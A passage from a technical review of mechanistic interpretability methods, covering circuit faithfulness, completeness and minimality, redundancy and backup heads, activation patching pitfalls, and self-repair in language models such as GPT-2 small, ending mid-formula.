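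Removing a circuit found by the combined search also hurt performance more than removing one of equal size found by noising alone. Chen and colleagues compared circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges on IOI, on the greater-than task and on a grammar task in which "Many girls insulted" should continue with "themselves". The gap was widest for the gradient-based method, which misses OR gates entirely. When the circuits ran without the rest of the model, the combined and noising versions performed about equally well overall, though the combined version did clearly better with the gradient-based method. Circuits from denoising alone did worse. Chen and colleagues concede that, without a clear gain in faithfulness, their contribution is mostly theoretical.

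Circuits from the combined search also varied less between runs. With 30 random seeds and 1,000-edge IOI circuits, pairs of noising circuits differed on more edges than pairs of combined circuits, by an average of 21.8 edges for greedy search, 4.7 for the gradient-based method and 89.6 for mask learning. The OR edges also fit what is known about IOI, since they usually come from heads of the same class, as when several Induction Heads feed one S-Inhibition Head. AND edges tend to come from heads of different classes. For example, an Induction Head needs both a Duplicate Token Head and a Previous Token Head.

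The counts of each type of gate are harder to interpret. If two circuits have exactly the same number of edges, each has as many unique edges as the other, so AND and OR edges must be equally common in any model. Chen and colleagues match the sizes only approximately, and they report that the proportions depend closely on the search method. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) has since used the three gates and the combined search to study how further training affects circuits.

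### How well the gates fit real components

Real components output numbers rather than true or false. Suppose the output is w(A + B), capped at 1. With w = 1 this is an OR gate, and with w = 0.5 it is the average of A and B. With w = 0.7, either component alone scores 0.7 and both together score 1, so keep + remove is 1.4. Calling this an OR gate or an ADDER gate would be arbitrary, and the total of 1.4 describes it better than either label. Chen and colleagues allow for such cases by ignoring effects below a threshold, so the label depends on the threshold chosen.

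Whether two components form an AND or an OR gate also depends on the metric. Suppose A and B each add 2 to the logit difference, which is −1 when both are ablated. Either component alone raises it to 1, so the model answers correctly with either or both, and measured by accuracy this is an OR gate. If the starting value is −3 instead, one component only raises the logit difference to −1 and the model needs both, so accuracy indicates an AND gate. Measured by logit difference, the components' effects are additive in both cases. KL divergence can make a single edge look almost redundant when it is not, because for small changes it grows roughly with the square of the change in logits. Removing two edges with equal, additive effects therefore increases it about four times as much as removing one.

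Chen and colleagues found that ADDER gates contributed significantly more to the output than AND or OR gates. Most of the effect therefore came from addition, the case where describing components as logic gates is least necessary. They also assume that the receiving component feeds directly into the output, because further gates in between would make the individual effects hard to separate.

### Overdetermination and preemption

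Philosophers have long discussed causes that are sufficient for an effect but not necessary, or necessary but not sufficient. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) discusses a standard example in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment and the bottle shatters. The bottle would still have shattered if only one of them had thrown a rock, so if a cause must be necessary for its effect, neither rock caused the bottle to break. This is called overdetermination, which *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) says usually refers to causes that are not necessary for the effects they contribute to.

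The same happens in a network if two neurons are each enough to raise a third close to its maximum. Neither is necessary while the other is intact, but the pair is jointly necessary. The later MLP blocks in GPT-2 small may be an example, since the model still worked when any one of them was removed but not when all of them were.

A component can also look necessary when it is removed alone, even though the model can do without it if another component is removed too. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) includes a toy network with pairs of components whose outputs cancel, so removing a whole pair changes nothing. Removing only one member would leave the other's output uncancelled and could change the answer.

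Single ablations are therefore unreliable in both directions, and there are too many combinations of components to test them all. GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triples and about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets in total. Mueller suggests greedy searches over sets of components, more varied prompts, and interventions that switch components on as well as off.

Preemption is a different kind of redundancy. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. Billy's rock did nothing, but it would have broken the bottle if Suzy had missed. Backup heads, which become active when another head stops working, follow this pattern. Mueller writes that ordinary ablation will find the main component, but will find the backup only after the main one has been removed. However, ablation finds the main component only if the backup doesn't fully compensate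 for its loss. Heimersheim and Nanda say that backups seem to compensate only partly in practice, which is why ablation can usually still find the main component.

Denoising also fails to recover the complete OR gate in cases of preemption. The main component was working during the clean run, so the backup's stored output is its inactive one, and pasting that into a corrupted run restores nothing. To see the backup work, researchers have to ablate the main component and let the backup recompute. If both components run live, the keep-and-remove scores cannot distinguish preemption from overdetermination, because both scores are 1 in either case. Researchers can distinguish them by recording the second component's output before and after ablating the first, because that output changes only if the second component is a backup.

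Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet shown a clear case of simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. He writes that when several components contribute to the same result, their effects usually add up, so each can be detected on its own. The OR edges that Chen and colleagues found in GPT-2 small a year later are some evidence of overdetermination, but the model is small and the edge labels depend on thresholds.

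*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* describes a direct check for redundancy. In each of four models, the researchers took the smallest circuit that reached a faithfulness of 0.85, deleted its edges and repeated the search on what remained. The best new circuits scored close to zero. This is good evidence against a second compact circuit of the same kind, though the researchers acknowledge that a backup could be spread over a much larger set of edges, or that finding one might require a different search objective.

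Neuroscientists have had similar arguments about brain areas. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* discusses the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus that can be sufficient for retrieving a memory, although researchers had argued in several studies that it was not necessary. According to the review, such studies show that an area is dispensable under particular conditions, not that it is unimportant. *A Deeper Look at the “Neural Correlate of Consciousness”* goes further and gives reasons to drop necessity from the definition of a neural correlate of consciousness. One reason is redundancy, since different groups of neurons might produce the same experience and the death of a few goes unnoticed.

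A component can also be necessary for an intermediate step without being necessary for the output. In another of Mueller's examples, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker would not have ducked without the boulder, and would not have survived without ducking, but the boulder was not necessary for survival. A circuit search can miss such components if it keeps only those that affect the final answer. For instance, an earlier circuit for continuing numbered lists in Pythia 70M contained a feature for "the next item" with nothing feeding into it. Mueller repeated the search with that feature's activation as the target and found features for particular numbers, then for sequences of numbers, and then for increasing sequences.

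### Averages and single prompts

F is an average over prompts, so a claim of necessity based on F is also about an average. If a component is necessary on one prompt in ten and has no effect on the rest, ablating it leaves 90% of the score. Averaging therefore makes the component look like a minor contributor on every prompt.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that many interpretability papers make stronger claims than their experiments support. Following Pearl, they distinguish three kinds of question: whether two things occur together, whether changing one changes the other, and whether changing one would have made a difference in a particular case. Ablating a circuit answers the second kind, for the chosen ablation and the tested prompts. It does not show that the circuit is the only place the behaviour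 could be located.

The main example is refusal, in which a model declines a harmful request. If researchers change some activations and the model refuses more often, they have learned that this change affects refusal under the conditions they tested. They have not identified a single mechanism behind all refusals, and the effect may not carry over to new ways of tricking the model. Researchers can also ask what change would have made the model refuse a particular request that it answered, but a correct answer applies only to that run.

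Joshi and colleagues consider most counterfactual claims about single cases unverifiable without controlled supervision. Mueller's earlier paper called counterfactuals easy to obtain in neural networks, because researchers can set any value they like. This seems right for a given prompt and ablation, since researchers can run the prompt with and without the ablation and see whether the answer changes. But the comparison gives them no reason to expect the same result on other prompts or with other replacement values.

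When its search finds that eight components are needed to predict a token, *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) limits the claim to that token in that context. Even for the same token and context, starting the search from different points often leads to different sufficient sets, so a component can belong to one of these sets without being necessary.

### Patches that open an unused route

A patch can also change the answer through a route the model does not normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can happen when researchers patch a single direction within a component's activation instead of the whole activation.

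Suppose a component's activation consists of two numbers, (u, w), and is (1, 0) on prompt A and (−1, 0) on prompt B. The value of u distinguishes the prompts, but no later component reads it. Later components do read w, and a higher w would push the answer towards A's, but w is 0 on both prompts. Any difference between the model's two answers must therefore come from elsewhere in the model. If researchers run prompt B and replace the whole activation with the one from A, w is still 0, so the answer does not change.

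Now suppose they patch only along the diagonal v = (1, 1)/√2. They measure how far each activation extends along v, which is p_A = 1/√2 for A and p_B = −1/√2 for B, and add the difference to B's activation:

patched = (−1, 0) + (p_A − p_B)·v = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The patch sets w to 1, a value it takes on neither prompt, and the answer moves towards A's. This change in w comes from the difference in u, which has no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues call u's direction disconnected and w's direction dormant. From the patch alone, v appears to be where the model stores the distinction between the prompts.

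Makelov and colleagues found this problem in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. A standard method, which uses gradient descent to search for a direction with the desired effect, found one in an MLP layer. Patching it made the model behave as if the names had changed position, although the layer as a whole contributes almost nothing to the task. Patching directions is not always misleading, since they also found a direction that does carry the position information and confirmed its role with further experiments on the mechanism. They argue that directions in the residual stream are less prone to the problem than those inside an MLP layer.

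The MLP result could also mean that the layer represents the information twice, in two directions whose effects normally cancel, and that the patch disturbs the balance. The algebra allows this, but Makelov and colleagues think it unlikely, because a direction with a similar patching effect probably exists in every MLP layer between two components that pass the information along. It would be strange if all of those layers contained pairs of representations that cancel exactly.

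Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, note that a patch can succeed through a route the model never uses, and that redundancy can prevent an ablation from revealing a feature the model does use. They conclude that necessity and sufficiency hold only relative to the interventions and contexts tested.

The problem also affects attempts to edit what a model knows by making a small, targeted change to one layer's weights. Hase and colleagues found that these edits work whether or not the fact seems to be stored in that layer. Makelov and colleagues show that patching one direction is approximately equivalent to such an edit. An edit can therefore succeed by activating a dormant route in a layer that had nothing to do with the fact.

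## Completeness and minimality

Suppose a model contains two identical circuits, C₁ and C₂, running in parallel, and it gives the right answer if either of them works. C₁ alone then performs as well as the whole model, so a researcher who finds only C₁ has a perfectly faithful circuit but only half of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues use this example to argue that faithfulness is not enough. They think training is unlikely to produce two perfectly redundant modules, but they expect more redundancy when researchers study a single narrow task.

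Their remedy is to remove the same components from the circuit and from the whole model, and to check whether the two still match. For a set K of components in C, the incompleteness score is

incompleteness(K) = |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

A circuit is complete if this gap is small for every K. In the OR case, let C₁ be a chain in which component a₁ feeds a₂, and C₂ a chain in which b₁ feeds b₂. The model scores 1 if at least one chain is intact and 0 otherwise.

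| Claimed circuit C | Removed set K | F(C∖K) | F(M∖K) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C₁ | Nothing | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C₁ | C₁ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C₁ and C₂ | C₁ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C₁ and C₂ | C₁ and C₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing C₁ shows that the claim "the circuit is C₁" leaves something out, because the model carries on without it.

Completeness alone is easy to achieve, since the whole model is a complete circuit for everything it does. Wang and colleagues therefore also want every component v in the circuit to matter. The minimality score measures how much v matters once a set K of other components has gone:

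minimality(v, K) = |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)|

A circuit is minimal if, for every v, there is some K that makes this score high. A good K disables whatever would otherwise compensate for the loss of v. If C contains both chains and nothing else has been removed, taking out any one of the four components changes nothing, so all four would seem unnecessary. If K is C₂, taking out a₁ lowers the score from 1 to 0.

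One well-chosen K is enough to show that a component matters. Completeness is harder to establish because it must hold for every K. Testing a sample of sets can refute it but cannot prove it, and the 26 heads of the IOI circuit have about 67 million subsets.

### The tests on the IOI circuit

To choose sets K for the IOI circuit, Wang and colleagues drew ten subsets at random, removed whole classes of heads such as the Name Mover Heads, and ran a greedy search for sets with a large gap. The random subsets and the classes all gave small gaps. The greedy search, which added one head at a time from a small random sample of candidates, found gaps of up to 3.09, compared with a full score of 3.56.

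They also ran the same tests on a smaller "naive" circuit of 13 heads, which leaves out the Negative and Backup Name Mover Heads. Although it is at least as faithful as the full circuit, it failed the easier completeness tests, because the model scored much higher than the naive circuit after the same removals. For example, after removing the Name Mover Heads, the model still has the backup heads that the naive circuit lacks. The greedy search found similarly large gaps between the model and each circuit.

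The easier tests therefore show that the full circuit captures redundancy that the naive one misses. This is progress, although part of it follows from how the eight backup heads were chosen. Wang and colleagues found them by removing the Name Mover Heads and looking for heads that then affected the output, so a test that removes the Name Mover Heads repeats the conditions used to select the backups. The random subsets may also be an easy test. They contain half of the circuit's heads on average, and with that many heads removed, the circuit and the model could agree simply because both perform badly.

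The greedy result means that the circuit's behavior can differ almost completely from the model's after certain heads are removed. Something outside the circuit's 26 heads must matter in those conditions, but the result does not show what it is. Wang and colleagues list sets of four to seven heads from different classes, but could not say what such combinations reveal. One set consists of a Negative Name Mover Head, an Induction Head and both Previous Token Heads. It is also unclear how common these failures are, because the search looked for the worst cases.

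In the minimality test, every head in the circuit had an effect of at least 1% of the full model's score for some set K of other heads removed. With all four S-Inhibition Heads removed, the circuit scored 0.24, and restoring any one of them raised the score to between 0.43 and 1.01. K was not always the rest of the head's class. For two of the fuzzy heads, Wang and colleagues removed the Negative Name Mover Heads instead. Two backup heads had the weakest effects, each moving the score only from 0.41 to 0.45.

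A head can pass the minimality test without doing what the researchers say it does, because the test measures only the size of the change in the circuit's score, not its direction. One Name Mover Head passes because removing it, after the other two have been removed, raises the circuit's score from 1.91 to 2.11, even though the head's supposed role is to increase that score.

### How the criteria relate

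If K is empty, the incompleteness score is |F(C) − F(M)|, which is the faithfulness gap. A circuit that matches the model poorly is therefore incomplete by definition, and a high score need not mean that the circuit omits a backup. The IOI circuit starts with a gap of 0.46. This cannot explain its failure, however, since at least 2.63 of the 3.09 must come from the removal. Researchers could separate the two by comparing how much each system loses:

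|[F(C) − F(C∖K)] − [F(M) − F(M∖K)]|

If K is the whole circuit, the incompleteness score is |F(∅) − F(M∖C)|, which is small exactly when C is necessary in the strict sense. A complete circuit is therefore both sufficient and necessary. Completeness also requires the score to be small when K is any part of the circuit.

Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, reach the same conclusion from a different definition. They call a parameter relevant if changing it affects the behaviour in at least one ablated version of the model. A complete circuit contains all the relevant parameters, and a minimal one contains only relevant parameters. By these definitions, the whole model is sufficient and necessary for everything it does but usually not minimal, so minimality is a separate requirement.

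Chang and Bergen's definition of completeness is stricter than the incompleteness score. Suppose two components outside C always cancel each other's outputs. Removing components from C doesn't disturb this cancellation, so every gap can be zero. But if one of the pair is ablated, the other affects the model's output. Both are therefore relevant, and C is incomplete by their definition.

Chang and Bergen consider completeness impractical to test in most cases and suggest settling for necessity and sufficiency. They look for small sets of parameters that can predict the next token from the current token alone. In Pythia 1B, 0.17% of the parameters outside the embeddings were enough to reproduce such predictions closely. They describe these subnetworks as necessary, sufficient and minimal but not necessarily complete, because other parameters might be able to do the same thing. The subnetwork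 is sufficient for predictions from one token, but the evidence for necessity is that ablating it badly damages the model's ordinary predictions.

### A second meaning of "complete"

Some later papers, including the one by Chen and colleagues, use "complete" to mean necessary. *Explaining the Explainer* (van Breda and Acar, 2026) does so for a transformer that writes equations to fit numerical data. When one of the circuits identified for the sine function was ablated, sine dropped out of the model's top three predictions. The test could not work for addition under resample ablation, because the plus sign stayed in the top three 99% of the time even when every component in the part of the model under study was ablated.

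In the OR case, a circuit can be complete in the later sense but not in the earlier one. The circuit {a₁, a₂, b₁} contains the first chain and half of the second. It is faithful because the first chain is intact. Removing it from the model breaks both chains, so the score falls to 0 and the circuit is complete in the later sense. But if K = {a₁, a₂} is removed from both the circuit and the model, the circuit has only b₁ left and scores 0, while the model still has the second chain and scores 1. The incompleteness score is therefore 1, which correctly reflects the missing b₂.

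In this example, the later definitions cannot all be satisfied at once. Van Breda and Acar count a circuit as minimal if removing any single component lowers its performance. A faithful circuit must contain one whole chain, and to be complete in their sense it must also contain at least one component of the other. But removing that extra component doesn't lower performance while the first chain works, so the circuit isn't minimal. Wang and colleagues' criteria avoid this problem because K can disable the first chain, and the circuit with all four components passes every test.

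### Statistical tests without a search over subsets

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced the search over subsets with statistical tests, which they applied to six circuits. Two were the known circuits of Tracr models, one that calculates the proportion of "x" and one that reverses a sequence. The other four came from trained models: IOI, greater-than, docstring and induction. The induction circuit continues repeated text, for example by completing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley".

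| Test | Null hypothesis | Circuits that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit outscores the model on 40% to 60% of prompts | Both Tracr circuits |
| Independence | Across prompts, the model's score without the circuit is unrelated to the whole model's score | Both Tracr circuits, induction |
| Minimality | Removing a given edge matters more than removing a random added edge, over 90% of the time | Both Tracr circuits, induction, docstring |
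| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than a random circuit less than 90% of the time | All four from trained models, against random circuits of limited size |
| Partial necessity | Removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random circuit at most 90% of the time | All four from trained models, against random circuits drawn from outside the circuit |

For equivalence, independence and minimality, the null hypothesis is that the circuit is good, so a circuit passes unless the data reject it. A test with too little data would therefore pass bad circuits too. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests pass a bad circuit. For sufficiency and partial necessity, a circuit passes only if the data reject the null hypothesis, which is stronger evidence but for a weaker claim.

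In the sufficiency test, the IOI and greater-than circuits beat random circuits with 90% of the model's edges, while the docstring and induction circuits beat random circuits with 30%. These circuits are therefore far better than chance, although none of them is statistically equivalent to the model.

The IOI circuit failed the minimality test even though Wang and colleagues had found that every head matters. These results are compatible because Shi and colleagues tested edges rather than heads, and removed each edge without first disabling its possible substitutes. In the OR case, every edge in the full circuit would fail such a test. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the IOI edges and about half of the greater-than edges with little effect on faithfulness. Some of these edges may be useless and others may be redundant, but measuring faithfulness alone cannot distinguish them.

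In the partial necessity test on the IOI and greater-than tasks, ablating only the circuit did more damage than ablating the entire model. This happened with resample ablation but not with zero ablation. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality, which is a problem for papers that use this damage to test completeness.

### Shrinking a circuit until every subset can be tested

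Another way to avoid sampling is to make the circuit very small. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, does this by changing the model. Each round of the procedure has four steps:

1. Rank the remaining edges by their estimated effect on the behaviour.
2. Cut the weakest 30%.
3. Train an adapter, a small set of added weights, so that the network matches the original model's predictions using only the remaining edges.
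4. Keep the cut if accuracy on the task and general language performance stay within set limits. Otherwise restore the previous state and try a smaller cut.

He tested four behaviours (IOI, induction, docstring and subject-verb agreement) on eight models, from GPT-2 small to models with four billion parameters. In 30 of the 32 combinations, the condensed circuit had fewer edges than the one found by the strongest standard method, which leaves the weights unchanged. The average reduction was 8.1-fold. The same procedure without training gave larger circuits in 29 of the 32 combinations, so most of the gain came from changing the weights rather than from a better search.

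In 19 runs, the circuit had 13 edges or fewer, so Senthil Kumar could test every subset. Eleven of these circuits had no smaller subset that was still faithful. Seven of the other eight had only one to three more edges than needed. In the last, the procedure had kept 12 edges when 3 were enough.

These tests settle minimality for the chosen threshold, but not completeness in Wang and colleagues' sense, which would also require removing each subset from the whole network and comparing the scores. Senthil Kumar did remove each whole circuit from the network. On IOI, this reduced median accuracy from 99% to 52%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, whereas removing the same number of random edges left it at 98%.

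Several results suggest that a condensed circuit still describes the original model fairly well. The condensed circuits gave the same answer as the original model on a median of 96.5% of test examples. In 10 of 11 cases, they predicted the original model's mistakes better than equally small circuits taken from that model did. Nearly all of their edges also rank highly in a standard search of the original model.

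The training only requires the outputs to match, so the internal computation can change. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the condensed circuit has 24 heads, including 17 of the 26 that Wang and colleagues identified. It lacks three of the eight backup heads. Senthil Kumar describes the result as a sufficient part of the published mechanism, not a reconstruction of it.

He also replaced the signal in the S-Inhibition Heads with one that should reverse the model's answer. The answer flipped in 93% of cases in the condensed circuit but only 64.5% in the unmodified model. The condensed circuit follows the published algorithm more closely than GPT-2 small does. One explanation is that the original has other routes to the answer, which the training made unnecessary. If so, condensation removes some of the redundancy that a test of completeness is supposed to find. This concern doesn't arise for models trained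 from the start to be sparse, since there is no earlier model to describe.

### Proofs instead of samples

Even an exhaustive test of subsets uses a finite sample of prompts. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* describes a way to prove that a circuit's output stays within a fixed distance of the model's on every input in a continuous region, such as all images that differ only slightly from a given one. The method feeds the same input to the circuit and the full network, and a verification program computes a guaranteed bound on the difference between their outputs across the region. A similar construction covers every value that the components outside the circuit can take as the input varies within such a region, so the proof does not depend on one choice of ablation.

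The same work distinguishes four grades of minimality and illustrates them with its toy network. The network takes two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂. Its six components output x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁ XOR x₂, x₁ XOR x₂, and 0, where XOR gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Combining all six outputs by XOR cancels the identical pairs and leaves x₂.

| Grade | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example |
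|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | At least one component whose removal breaks it | Components 1 to 5 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | Components 1, 2 and 3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any set of components breaks it | Components 2 and 4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | Component 1 |

None of components 1, 2 and 3 can be removed alone without an effect, but 2 and 3 can be removed together. A greedy search that removes one component at a time can therefore stop too early. The search will always reach a subset-minimal circuit if adding components never makes a faithful circuit unfaithful. The IOI results violate this condition under an ordinary faithfulness threshold. The full circuit contains the naive one but matches the model less closely, so a threshold set between their gaps from the model would accept the smaller circuit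 and reject the larger. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* proves that the condition holds for certain combinations of its guarantees.

The experiments used small image classifiers. Of the circuits chosen by testing sample inputs, only 46.5% stayed within the limit across the whole region on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and 19.2% did on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. All of the certified circuits stayed within the limit, and they were only slightly larger. But certifying a CIFAR-10 circuit took about 50 minutes on average, while sampling took less than a second, and current verification programs cannot handle the largest models.

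These proofs cover faithfulness and size, but not completeness. In the OR case, C₁ alone would meet all four grades of minimality even though it omits half of the mechanism. The circuit with both chains would meet none of them, because removing any one part does not break it.

*Certified Circuits* (2026) offers a different kind of guarantee, that the discovered circuit will stay the same under a limited number of changes to the dataset. The method uses random deletions from the dataset and leaves a component undecided when its place in the circuit is not stable enough. This protects against circuits that depend on a few particular examples, but not against a search that misses the same backup component every time.

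## Backup components and self-repair

Removing all three Name Mover Heads lowered the logit difference by only 5%, even though these heads copy "Mary" to the end of the example sentence. Wang and colleagues tried this because most kinds of head in the circuit came in several copies, and they wanted to check that they had not missed any.

They then searched the damaged model for heads that directly affect the output, using the method they had used to find the Name Mover Heads. It replaces one head's output with its output on a sentence about three unrelated names, but only along the head's direct route to the logits, and holds all other attention heads fixed. Heads that had helped only slightly before the knockout now contributed most to the right answer. Wang and colleagues named eight of them Backup Name Mover Heads, selecting those that had an effect above 2%, an arbitrary cut-off, and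 did not already belong to another class.

Before the knockout, the eight heads had little in common. Four attended to names and copied them, much as the Name Mover Heads do. Two attended equally to "Mary" and the first "John" and copied both. One favoured the first "John", which works against the right answer. The last attended to the second "John", and Wang and colleagues describe it in one place as copying that name and in another as writing negatively. The word "backup" therefore describes only how these heads respond to one knockout. The two Negative Name Mover Heads also helped to compensate by opposing the right answer less, and one began to support it.

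In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the knockout on their own prompts. The logit difference fell by 11%, from 2.57 to 2.29, while the eight backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. This contribution rose gradually as they removed more of the Name Mover Heads. To check that the backups caused the recovery, they removed the Name Mover Heads again and froze the backups at their outputs from the undamaged run. This lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, only about half of the 1.11 by which the backups' contribution had risen, so other components probably made up part of the loss when the backups could not respond. Removing the Name Mover Heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects, as expected for an OR gate.

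### Direct effect, total effect and self-repair

A component's direct effect is what it adds to the output itself. Its total effect is how much the output falls when researchers ablate it and let all later components respond. If nothing later responds, the two are equal. The difference between them is self-repair:

self-repair = direct effect − total effect

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives an example in which a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct next token. Replacing the head's output with one from unrelated text, which adds roughly nothing to that logit, lowers the logit by only 0.2. The self-repair is therefore 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, so later parts of the model have made up 60% of the loss. If the logit had fallen by 0.8 instead, the result would be −0.3, which Rushing and Nanda call breakage because later components do worse without the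 head.

The formula works only for components that write directly to the output. A Duplicate Token Head acts at the second "John", several words before the end of the sentence, so it can affect the prediction only through later attention heads. Its direct effect is zero and its total effect is large because of its position in the circuit, not because self-repair failed.

Self-repair can also arise in two different ways, which *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) illustrates with a toy model. The model's output is y = x + f, where x is a component that normally equals the input u, and f is a later component that responds to it.

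- Erasure: f = −x. The later component always cancels the earlier one, so y is always 0.
- Backup: f = 0 while x = u, and f = u otherwise. The later component does nothing until x fails, so y is always u.

In both cases, setting x to zero leaves y unchanged, so the total effect is zero and the self-repair is complete. However, only the second model contains a backup component.

### The Hydra effect

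McGrath and colleagues looked for self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. They used 1,209 prompts that require a fact to complete, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of" (baseball). They ablated one attention or MLP layer at a time, replacing its output with its outputs on 15 other prompts, and measured the logit of the token that the intact model had ranked first.

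"The Hydra Effect" (McGrath et al., 2023) found that, for most prompts and layers, ablating a layer had a smaller total effect than the layer's direct effect. This was unexpected because an ablation removes the layer's own contribution and may also disrupt later layers. On one prompt, for example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. The paper named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when it lost one.

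Late MLP layers produced much of the compensation. In the intact model, they often lower the logit of the leading token, and they lower it less when the attention layer that promoted the token is ablated. This is closer to the erasure model than to the backup model. After ablations in earlier layers, changes in attention contributed more than MLP layers did. When layer 23 of 32 was ablated, almost all the compensation came from MLP layers. Compensation was also most predictable at that layer, where a linear fit on the direct effect explained 92% of the variance.

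In the middle layers, where these effects were strongest, they restored about 70% of the lost logit. Ablating an attention layer that added 1 to the logit would therefore lower the logit by only about 0.3. McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers, so they could not tell whether the same heads took over each time.

### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda removed one attention head at a time and used general text instead of a single task. They tested Pythia 1B on a million tokens from The Pile, its training dataset, and then tested other models, including GPT-2 and Llama. Each head matters for only a small share of tokens, so they averaged their results over the 2% of tokens where that head had the largest direct effect.

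Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete and varied widely from token to token. For one head in Pythia 410M, the compensation was negligible on some tokens and exceeded the original effect on others, where removing the head improved the prediction. Another head often had a large direct effect, but the size of that effect had no clear relation to what happened when the head was ablated. A figure like the 70% for factual recall is an average for certain layers on one kind of prompt, so it gives little guidance about a particular head on a particular token.

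Some of the repair involves no change in any later head or MLP block. Before a transformer computes its logits, a normalisation step (LayerNorm, or a close variant in some models) divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Ablating a head usually shortens the stream, so the division shrinks everything else less than before. If S is the divisor before the ablation and S′ the divisor after it, the change in the correct token's logit due to the head and this step is

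change = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit − (S/S′) × direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.30 and the second is 0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21. The result is nearly the same as in the earlier example, although no component has taken over from the missing head.

Rushing and Nanda measured this ratio for a head in Pythia 160M. It was above 1 on 91% of the selected tokens with resample ablation and on all of them with zero ablation. They estimate that, in many layers, normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They had to cap each token's share at 0% and 100% to get a usable average, and they treat the figure as rough. Elsewhere they describe it as up to about 30% of self-repair, which is a smaller amount. For a head with a direct effect of 0.5 and self-repair of 0.3, normalisation would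 offset about 0.15 by the first description and at most about 0.09 by the second.

They also traced the erasure by late MLP layers to individual neurons. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. In the final MLP layer of Llama 7B, which has 11,008 neurons, the neuron that repaired most restored at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases.

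However, the neurons involved change with the prompt. For one head in Pythia 160M, no neuron was among the top ten repairers on more than 16% of tokens. Rushing and Nanda also suspect that roughly 40% of the neurons in the layer make small changes that largely cancel out. Ranking thousands of fluctuating neurons after the fact will always put some large changes at the top, so the result is weaker evidence for a few dedicated repair neurons than it first appears.

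### Copy suppression

The Negative Name Mover Heads provide the best-understood case of self-repair. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied one of them, the head at position 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small (counting from zero), on general web text. They found that it mainly does one thing, in three steps:

1. Earlier components predict a token that has already appeared in the text. After "All's fair in love and", they predict "love".
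2. The head detects the prediction and attends back to the earlier "love".
3. It lowers the logit of "love", which makes "war" more likely.

To test this account, they removed everything from the head's output except the suppression of tokens the model was already predicting. The remaining output preserved 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions, measured by KL divergence.

On an IOI prompt, the Name Mover Heads predict "Mary", which has already appeared, so a Negative Name Mover Head attends to "Mary" and lowers its logit. When the Name Mover Heads are knocked out, the prediction is weaker and the Negative Name Mover Head suppresses it less, so the logit difference falls by less than the Name Mover Heads had been adding. McDougall and colleagues calculated how much each later head's contribution changed after the knockout, and the two Negative Name Mover Heads accounted for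 39% of the total self-repair. The later of these two heads also compensates for the earlier one. When the earlier head is missing, the prediction stays strong, and the other, a layer later, lowers it more.

Most of the rest came from the backup heads, which work in the opposite way. They attend less to a name when the Name Mover Heads copy it, so removing the Name Mover Heads makes the backups attend to the name more and copy it. To find the signal that reduces the backups' attention, McDougall and colleagues removed the part of the Name Mover Heads' output that directly raises the logit of "Mary", but this made little difference to most backup heads. Those heads must be responding to something else in the output, which the researchers could not identify.

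### Recent work in larger models

Erasure and copy suppression both involve a component that was opposing the answer before the ablation. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that this explains self-repair in general. They tested four models with seven to nine billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, on judging whether factual statements are true or false. In each model, one or two "core" neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the total effect on the answer.

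Instead of simply removing the core signal, they varied its strength, λ. At λ = 1 the core neurons have their normal values, at λ = 0 they carry no information about whether the statement is true, and at λ = −1 they have the values from a matched statement with the opposite answer. Ahmad and colleagues then measured what each later unit, such as a neuron, contributed to the right answer. They found that the contribution follows a straight line:

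contribution = b + γλ

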